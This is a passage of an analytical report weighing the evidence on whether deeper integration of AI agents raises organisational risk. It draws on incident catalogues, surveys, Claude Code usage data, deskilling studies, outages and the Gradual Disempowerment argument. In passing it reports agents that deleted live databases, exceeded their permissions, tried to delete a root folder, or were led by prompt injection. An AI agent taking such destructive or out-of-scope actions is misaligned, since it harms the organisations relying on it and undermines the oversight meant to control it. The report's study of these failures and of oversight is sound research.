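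Both figures can be correct, because the two catalogues count attacks differently. Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Kumar and colleagues counted misuse and campaigns together with other attacks. Someone deciding whether to spend more on preventing accidents or attacks could reach opposite conclusions depending on which catalogue they used.

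Wang, Alam and colleagues found that 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker, mostly using prompt injection. Prompt injection accounted for only two of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. Demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to which failures have already hurt companies, but they are still useful because researchers look for flaws that an attacker might exploit later.

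The reports contain mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source available and corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. Two more conflicted with their sources. One was a headline that blamed an agent for erasing a completed series of a Swedish TV programme, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that people were at fault.

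### The missing denominator

The number of eligible incidents without an attacker in that catalogue rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This could mean that agents became more dangerous, that companies used many more of them, or that journalists and researchers paid more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines all three:

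Recorded incidents = number of tasks × harmful failures per task × chance that a failure enters the catalogue

Suppose shallow and deep agents each do a million tasks. Shallow agents fail harmfully in 200, and 5% of those failures become public. Deep agents fail harmfully in 100, but 40% of those failures become public. The catalogue then has 10 records about shallow agents and 40 about deep ones, which makes deep agents look four times as dangerous even though they fail harmfully half as often.

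Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the problem with conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The researchers estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. They estimate that harmful or inadequate responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but that the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots.

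These catalogues contain no comparable estimate for agents inside companies. Nobody has counted how many agents run without an incident at each depth of integration, and press coverage can't provide that number. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and the harms that journalists choose to report. The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases reporting at first, but individual incidents may attract less coverage once the technology becomes routine.

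Wang, Alam and colleagues avoid part of this problem by running their own experiments, so they know the total number of runs as well as the number of failures. They rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 offline tests, nearly all with a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause, and ran agents in both versions. In their reconstruction of the Replit accident, the agent's software tests shared a database with the live site, and current models wiped live records in about half of the runs. When the software tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived all 15 runs.

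Across the reconstructions, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The Replit comparison is close to a fair test of one dimension of depth, because only the agent's access to live data changes. However, the repeat rates apply only to settings that contain the hazard, and nobody knows how many companies have such a setting. Old incidents can also be a poor guide to new models. In 51 of the 108 reconstructions, none of the five models repeated the mistake in the main runs.

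### What an incident report would need to include

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and the companies using agents keep activity logs, details of the model and its software, and a record of the tools involved, including how the agent gained access to each one, for example by using an employee's credentials. Public databases usually lack this information because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues would also record the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person last intervened, whether the agent faced an approval gate, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed.

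To estimate how risk changes with depth, researchers would need most of these details and a few others:

| Information to record | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| The account's permissions and whose credentials the agent used | Authority |
| All the data it could read, including data it did not use | Data access |
| Approval gates and actions since a person last intervened | Place in the workflow |
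| Other agents and programs that used its output | Links |
| Work that stopped or needed redoing without the agent | Dependence |
| Model, version, task and length of the run | Effects of capability and autonomy |
| Time taken to notice, stop and reverse the fault | Oversight |
| Money or data lost, and how much people recovered | Size of the loss |
| Similar tasks completed safely, and near misses | Rate of failure |

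Existing reporting laws won't supply most of this information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, such as deaths, major infrastructure failures or serious damage to property. A $4,000 payment to the wrong supplier would probably not qualify. Mengesha and colleagues add that these reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

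Near misses are especially important because they show how often people or software stop a fault in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the rate of failures separately from the chance that a failure does harm. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Automatic logs alone would not be enough. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

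For each incident, a company could record the same information about a few randomly chosen successful runs, a method that epidemiologists call a case-control study. It then wouldn't have to record every successful run in detail. Suppose agents had write access to live systems in 60% of incidents but only 20% of successful runs. The odds of write access would be 60 to 40 in incidents and 20 to 80 in successful runs, or six times as high in incidents. If incidents are rare, runs with write access would be roughly six times as likely to end in an incident as other runs.

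A comparison between depths of integration would need to match models and tasks, since a company may give agents write access only for its hardest jobs. It would also need an equally thorough search for faults at every depth. An agent's wrong payment leaves a record in the bank account, but if a clerk pastes an agent's bad draft into the ledger, there may be no sign that an agent wrote it.

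## Measurements, surveys and interviews from organisations that use agents

Incident catalogues cover only cases where something went wrong. Surveys, interviews and usage records also cover some routine use, so they can show how deeply organisations have integrated agents and how staff supervise them. They are weaker evidence about harm, because most of the figures are self-reported or come from companies that sell agents or protection against them.

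### How deep deployments were in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 agents already in production or in a pilot.

Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve a treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

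These agents were more deeply integrated on some dimensions than on others. Several teams kept their agent's authority narrow. One agent wrote bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system, and changes made by some agents with write access had to pass rule-based checks before going live. Access to data was wider, with 69% of the surveyed agents retrieving confidential or sensitive information. Only 7.5% mainly served other software instead of people, which suggests few direct links to other systems. These figures do not measure how much the organisations depended on their agents.

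The number of steps an agent takes measures its autonomy more than its depth of integration. The agent at PocketOS, for example, needed only one command to delete a company's database.

Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of respondents used human judgement to evaluate their agents, while 52% used another model as a judge, often alongside people. Human evaluation here includes experts helping to test an agent during development, so the 74% is not the share of agents whose output a person checks before anyone uses it. In production, teams that used a model as a judge typically sent its low-confidence cases to an expert and sampled the rest.

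Only 31 people answered that question. The question about steps got 60 answers, which would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the sample were random. It was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at Berkeley and professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. People who attend a summit on agents may be ahead of most companies in using agents, and a company with a poorly supervised agent may prefer not to discuss it.

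### Supervision in 2026

In a January 2026 survey of IT and security staff, reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents with full autonomy. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required a person's approval, only 11% blocked the action automatically, and 24% required a log entry, which may help staff find a mistake later but doesn't prevent it.

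Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that monitoring was periodic at 59% of organisations. In a separate survey of about 200 organisations, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 46% said they were already scaling agents across several departments and live workflows.

We can't tell from these surveys whether supervision has loosened since 2025, because they used different questions and sampled different kinds of people. For example, an agent that takes eight steps and then asks for consent would count among the 68% in the first survey, and its owner could reasonably choose either of the two most common answers in the second.

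### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Usage records show what people do, which may differ from what they report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* drew on millions of interactions with the company's models, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Anthropic study found that experienced users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often.

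New users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. A turn is the work the agent does after a message from the user.

Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this, since at least some experienced users must still have been watching. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad action before it happens, but once they turn approvals off, interrupting is their only way to stop the agent.

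For the same reason, more interruptions don't necessarily mean more vigilance. Some may replace refusals that users used to make at the approval gate. Experienced users also left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the records don't show how many of those turns contained a mistake that someone should have caught. Some people may have stopped checking while others got better at it, and an average could hide both changes.

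There are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes in its study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Some users may have wanted to give it more independence from the start and only changed the setting later. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones for whom the agent worked well, since someone whose files it deleted in session 20 may have stopped using it.

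Even someone watching closely can only stop slow mistakes, and would probably not have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Most turns in Claude Code are short, and the median of about 45 seconds barely changed during the study. The near-doubling in the length of the longest runs applies only to the 99.9th percentile, but these rare runs are also the hardest to watch from start to finish.

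Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue. A later analysis by Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week, which gives users plenty of opportunity to tire.

But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose Claude Code makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful user might refuse all 20, and ten harmless requests they no longer want. A careless user might refuse 30 at random, which on average would stop fewer than one harmful request. Both users approve 97%. To tell them apart, a company would have to plant known errors among the requests, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

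Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which software takes over most of the approvals, the default on several of its plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more proposed code changes. The safety comparison is directly relevant to whether removing human approval raises risk, but Anthropic sells the product and chose the measures. The productivity figure is harder to interpret, because teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive. The new default also makes later usage records ambiguous, because a user who never approves an action may have learned to trust the agent or may just have kept the default setting.

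### AI use and unstable software

Usage records from a coding agent don't show whether the code worked once it was in use. DORA, a Google research programme, covers that later stage in its annual survey of software professionals. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, a measure of how often changes to live software fail or need unplanned repairs. In the 2025 report, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

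DORA's measure of AI use includes chat assistants whose code a developer pastes in by hand, so it mixes shallow and deep integration. One explanation DORA's researchers offered in 2024 was that AI helps developers write larger changes, which are more likely to break something. That could happen even if no agent had access to a live system.

A correlation across firms also can't settle whether AI caused the instability. Suppose that 20% of changes fail at companies with old, tangled software and 10% fail at companies with modern software, whether or not they use AI. If 80% of heavy AI users have old software but only 20% of light users do, the average failure rates are:

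Heavy users: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

Light users: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

In this example, heavy users have 50% more failures even though AI has no effect. The bias could also run the other way if the best-run teams adopt AI first, because their good habits may hide some of the harm it does. Following the same teams before and after they adopt an agent would remove the effect of differences that stay constant, such as old software. The comparison would still be misleading if teams adopted the agent just as they took on a difficult project.

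### Interviews with developers at IBM

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. All had worked on reducing the risks of agents they were building for users.

Nineteen developers raised concerns about inaccuracy, which they found harder to control when an agent worked through many turns and errors compounded. Seven described failures that accumulated across systems with several models, tools and agents. One developer set a minimum accuracy of 80% for an IT agent because they thought a less accurate one would harm the system it was supposed to help. Another team's IT agent drew the attention of the company's cybersecurity staff when it tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the other folders on a computer.

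Monitoring was a common worry, with sixteen developers concerned about actions that nobody could explain or trace. One said that clients in regulated industries needed a record of every step, and another pointed out that a team can't easily fix an output it can't reproduce.

Eight developers said it was unclear who was accountable for an agent's actions. One worked on a system that combined agents from different teams, which made it hard to tell whose agent had failed. Developers also disagreed about whether to blame the people using the agents. One thought an office worker was to blame if the tool worked badly, while another worried that a company might fire an employee for an agent's mistake. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built. In one case, another team's tool introduced a vulnerability, which that team did not prioritise fixing, so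 the developers who relied on the tool had to look for a workaround.

These accounts give some first-hand evidence of problems that Reid and colleagues had described mainly from expert reasoning. They also support the concern about shared blind spots. Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because these used language models too. One said that a checking agent adds another point of failure.

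The numbers show how many people raised each subject, so seven mentions of compounding errors don't mean that a fifth of IBM's agents had them. The developers all worked for one company and probably knew more about risk than most developers. The interviews did not compare shallow and deep deployments.

They do show another reason why such comparisons are difficult. Developers often reduced risk by making their agents shallower or less autonomous. Seven had users approve or revise actions, eight restricted the tools an agent could use, and fifteen replaced some of the agent's freedom with fixed steps or responses. A company may therefore keep its least reliable agents shallow and give its most reliable ones more access. A survey could then find more errors among shallow agents even if more access would make every agent more dangerous.

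Commercial pressure works against these restrictions. Twelve developers said that safeguards could make an agent less useful, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that safeguards required. Developers may therefore give an agent access to make a product more useful, without new evidence that the agent is safe.

### Risk scenarios written by a model

Interviews cover only the risks that developers have noticed. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* tried to anticipate others by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write its 8,356 workplace scenarios. The researchers took job tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked the model for up to five risks per task. The model also labelled each scenario's severity and whether the agent assisted or replaced a worker.

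Erroneous actions were the largest category, at 30.6% of the scenarios. Where an agent replaced the worker, the model's scenarios more often included consequences for the organisation, such as financial losses and failed operations. These are anticipated risks, not observed events, and the researchers warn that the percentages do not estimate how often the risks occur in real workplaces.

Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated the plausibility of some of the scenarios, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings covered only about 100 of the 8,356 generated scenarios. Another model rated the full set higher, at 4.81. A plausible scenario can still be very rare, and a list of plausible scenarios can leave out important risks. The researchers also collected 222 real incidents, which led them to create a category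 for geopolitical and security risks that included none of the generated scenarios.

The instructions also shaped the results. The researchers told the model to consider how people interact with agents, and many scenarios describe workers who misunderstand an agent or trust it too much. The collection is a useful checklist for a company about to deploy an agent, but it can't show whether deeper integration makes any item on the list more likely.

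### The claim that 65% of organisations had an incident

Security companies and the trade press often repeat that 65% of organisations had an incident involving an AI agent within a year. The figure comes from a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance. The survey received 418 online responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling companies' agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's staff analysed the answers.

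The Alliance's press release refers to "AI agent-related incidents" without reproducing the survey question. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes them as security incidents "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". This could include automation that uses no language model, as well as attacks like the Drift theft, in which the chatbot itself did not malfunction. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, nevertheless presents agents as the cause.

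The survey's figures on consequences are also easy to misuse, because they appear to cover only organisations that had an incident. The figures are 61% for data exposure, 43% for disruption to operations and 35% for financial costs. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token Security, reports the last figure as one in three enterprises. If it covers only the 65% of organisations that had an incident, the share of all surveyed organisations with financial costs is 35% of 65%, or about 23%.

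No respondent reported an incident without a material effect on the business. That is surprising, because security teams deal with many minor incidents. Respondents may have remembered only the serious ones, or the questionnaire may have allowed small lapses to count as material. Simko's wording for the most common consequence, "data exposure or mishandling of sensitive data", covers both a stolen customer database and a file saved in the wrong folder.

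Simko also sees a contradiction between the 68% of organisations that were confident they could see their agents and the 82% that had discovered an unknown one. Both can be true, because a company that searches thoroughly is more likely to find unknown agents than one that never looks. More worryingly, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so many unused agents may still have access.

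Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published five days before the 65% figure, reported a lower figure from a different survey.

| | Published 16 April 2026 | Published 21 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 445 | 418 |
| Dates of survey | September and November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Sponsor | Zenity | Token Security |
| Incident in the past year | 47% | 65% |

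Both sponsors sell security for AI agents. The gap of 18 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Incidents may have risen over the winter, but the two surveys may also have had different kinds of respondents, or the phrase "autonomous workflow" may have covered more events. In the earlier survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, a figure that seems to include everyone who did not answer "never".

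Neither headline figure is evidence of whether depth raises risk. The Alliance could look for some evidence in the January survey by comparing incidents at organisations with fully autonomous agents and at those that kept a person involved in most tasks. These groups would contain about 54 and 100 respondents, so a difference of less than roughly 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Autonomy is also only a rough stand-in for depth, and organisations that watch their agents closely may discover more incidents.

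The survey of about 200 organisations in Infosecurity Magazine also gave a figure of 65%, but for agents that acted outside their intended scope. Its response times are more useful for judging oversight. Only 32.2% of respondents could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours. A company that takes four hours to contain its accounts-payable assistant can still stop a payment held for a weekly run, but probably not one that the assistant sends immediately.

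## Whether an organisation can still work without its agents

The cost of switching off an agent that may be faulty depends on whether the work can continue without it. Suppose the accounts-payable assistant starts behaving oddly, and a real fault would cost $500,000 if it kept running. If clerks can take over, a week without the assistant costs $5,000 in overtime, so stopping it makes sense once the chance of a real fault exceeds 1%. If nobody can take over, suppliers stop delivering and the same week costs $200,000, so stopping it makes sense only once the chance exceeds 40%. A company that depends on its agent therefore has good reason to keep running an agent it suspects is faulty, even if the off switch works perfectly well.

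| What the company has lost | Effect when the agent stops | Way to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Staff work slowly or miss errors they once caught | Practice or hiring |
| Manual procedures and records | Staff lack instructions, permissions or a list of unfinished work | Rebuild them from emails and bank statements |
| A choice of model supplier | Many agents stop at once, and nobody in the company can fix them | Wait, or adapt the agents to another model |

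### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of the research concerns skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, who had little to do for long periods and then had to handle unusual faults that demanded more skill than normal work.

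Unused skills decay. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. That operator then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or the last correction.

Taking over also requires knowing what is happening at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm has no such preparation. Watching a screen doesn't solve this, because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers can make them keep a log, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

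The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors had not. A company that tests its clerks within a year of introducing an agent may get a reassuring result that no longer holds ten years later.

The problem is worse when an agent is reliable, because clerks who take over only once every three years don't stay in practice as they would if the agent broke down every week. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, and suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The argument is based on plants that needed fast physical control, so it applies less directly to office work that can wait a day.

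### Doctors before and after AI help

Skill loss was common in the workplace scenarios that a model wrote for *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, but medicine offers evidence from real work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

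The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The integration was shallow, since the system only marked the screen and left every decision to the doctor.

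The fall may have other causes. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

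Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. If so, an organisation could recover faster, because a doctor who has got used to waiting for the marks on the screen might start searching properly again within days, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

A newer Norwegian trial gives some support to the more hopeful explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

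| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once the AI is gone.

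The Norwegian trial is not decisive either. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The AI system didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

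Even if AI caused the whole fall in Poland, a clinic might still be better off with it. Budzyń and colleagues cite randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. Suppose that a clinic gains 8.1 points when the system is on and loses 6.0 when it is off. The two effects cancel out when the system is off for a share *x* of examinations:

8.1 × (1 − *x*) = 6.0 × *x*, so *x* = 57%

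A clinic that used the system more than 43% of the time would find more adenomas overall, and a rare outage would make little difference. This would not hold if the doctors were like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from AI, because nothing would then offset any loss of skill.

### Staff who never learn the skill

A company can also run short of skill because new staff never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before, and then took a quiz without AI.

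The programmers who'd had the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference Shen and Tamkin give as 17%. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an agent's work. Less practice may explain this, as the median programmer ran into only one error with the assistant and three without it.

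Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how programmers used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
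| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, so the table can't show that asking for explanations would raise anyone's score.

The experiment lasted about an hour, while people build professional skills over months or years. The participants didn't need Trio for their jobs, and nobody compared the assistant with help from a colleague, which might also reduce learning. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they leave people with less to do, but did not test this.

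In a reading test with 168 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had just lost AI help solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for people who never had it. They also skipped more problems, so lower motivation may explain part of the gap. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Participants chose whether to ask, however, so this may be partly because people who struggle with puzzles ask more often.

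The effect also seems to depend on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite competitions. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising.

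A company may not notice either pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Output can therefore keep rising while the number of staff who could do the work without AI falls.

### Lost procedures and records

Even skilled staff need system access and a record of work in progress to take over from an agent. Suppose a company gives its accounts-payable assistant sole control of the invoice mailbox, as Microsoft recommends for its own agent, and later withdraws the clerks' unused permission to enter invoices. When the assistant stops, the clerks have to find out which invoices it has paid, which it has queried and which are waiting for a delivery. If this information is only in the assistant's notes, they may have to go through hundreds of emails.

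Withdrawing the clerks' permissions follows the rule of least privilege, so good security can increase dependence on the agents. The company could instead keep emergency accounts that stay disabled until a manager activates them.

Lost skill and missing records both slow recovery. At 800 invoices a month, about 40 arrive each working day. A practised clerk who enters five an hour can keep up. A clerk who is out of practice and has to search for missing information might manage three an hour, or 24 a day. After ten working days, the backlog is 160 invoices. The company could adapt Bainbridge's remedy and have clerks process one day's invoices by hand each month. This would take about one working day and would reveal missing permissions and records as well as lost skill.

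*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) looked for this kind of hidden dependence by asking knowledge workers to go without language models for four days and keep a diary. The method could work for a whole department, although a planned drill is easier than a surprise failure because staff can finish urgent work beforehand.

### When the supplier fails

On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's services failed for about three and a half hours. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the company's explanation. At the worst point, 75% of requests failed, both in ChatGPT and in the interface that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. Scheduled maintenance on a database behind the login system had disabled both of the copies that the system read from, a common-mode failure.

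Other suppliers have had outages too. Schoon (2026) reports in *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* that several of Anthropic's services failed on 29 September. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services.

Little is known about how companies that depend on agents coped with OpenAI's outage. It happened on a Saturday afternoon, California time, when most offices were closed, so it was a mild test. On a weekday, it would have most affected companies whose work can't wait, such as those whose agents answer customers' calls.

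A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection regulator objected to it. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced developers even did better without ChatGPT. But in 2023 developers mostly copied its answers by hand, and they could turn to other tools. The study suggests that a shallow tool is easy to do without, though it provides little evidence about agents that now run whole workflows.

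A second supplier helps if the two rarely fail together. Suppose a company works 2,000 hours a year and each supplier is down for 0.5% of that time, or ten hours. If the outages are independent, both suppliers are down together for about three minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a fault at Cloudflare, they are down together for about an hour. The company also has to test its agents on the second supplier's model beforehand, because instructions that work well on one model may fail on another.

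Financial regulators worry about many firms depending on the same suppliers. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators, central banks and finance ministries, listed this dependence among the ways AI could threaten the financial system. It also warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms behave alike in markets, which is the problem of agents' shared blind spots on a larger scale. A survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published the same month found that three suppliers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model providers, though this doesn't show how much important work relied on those three.

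Fallbacks that would work for a single firm are weaker when many firms rely on the same few agent providers. If one bank's agents stop, it can hire temporary staff and its customers can use another bank, but neither option helps much if most banks' agents stop at the same time.

### From dependent organisations to Gradual Disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take the concern about dependence much further. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. The argument has six steps:

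1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
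5. Problems spread between systems, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If enough systems drift away from human interests together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even be unable to survive.

Being needed gives employees influence. If a finance director orders clerks to pay a fraudulent invoice, they can refuse or resign, and the director has to take this into account because nobody else can make the payment. An AI assistant that pays on instruction removes this obstacle, even if it never makes a mistake.

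Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, which need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. They expect competition to push institutions in this direction, because firms that keep strict human oversight may lose to firms that do not. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the change harder to reverse.

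*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption shared by this and similar scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. For much of that time, people would still have votes, savings and jobs to defend. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or a collapse in consumer spending, and any of these might slow AI development.

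Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments, and that some remedies would create new dependence. If the state supported everyone who lost a job to AI, for example, it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Their reply shows that resistance could fail, but not that it probably would.

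The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Countries that already have such institutions might keep them even if most tax revenue came from AI.

A further objection is that people can control institutions without working in them. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for, and citizens could own AI systems in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through ownership or state payments while losing influence, which they call relative disempowerment. They would point out that property rights rely on courts and police, which people currently staff. The disagreement is then about whether legal rights would keep their force if the state no longer needed people to uphold them.

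The studies of skill and outages mainly address part of the third step. They test whether people can still do the work without AI, which affects how easily an institution could reverse course. None tests whether an institution that needs people less also listens to them less. The Polish clinics may have come to rely on AI, but they still needed doctors to perform colonoscopies.

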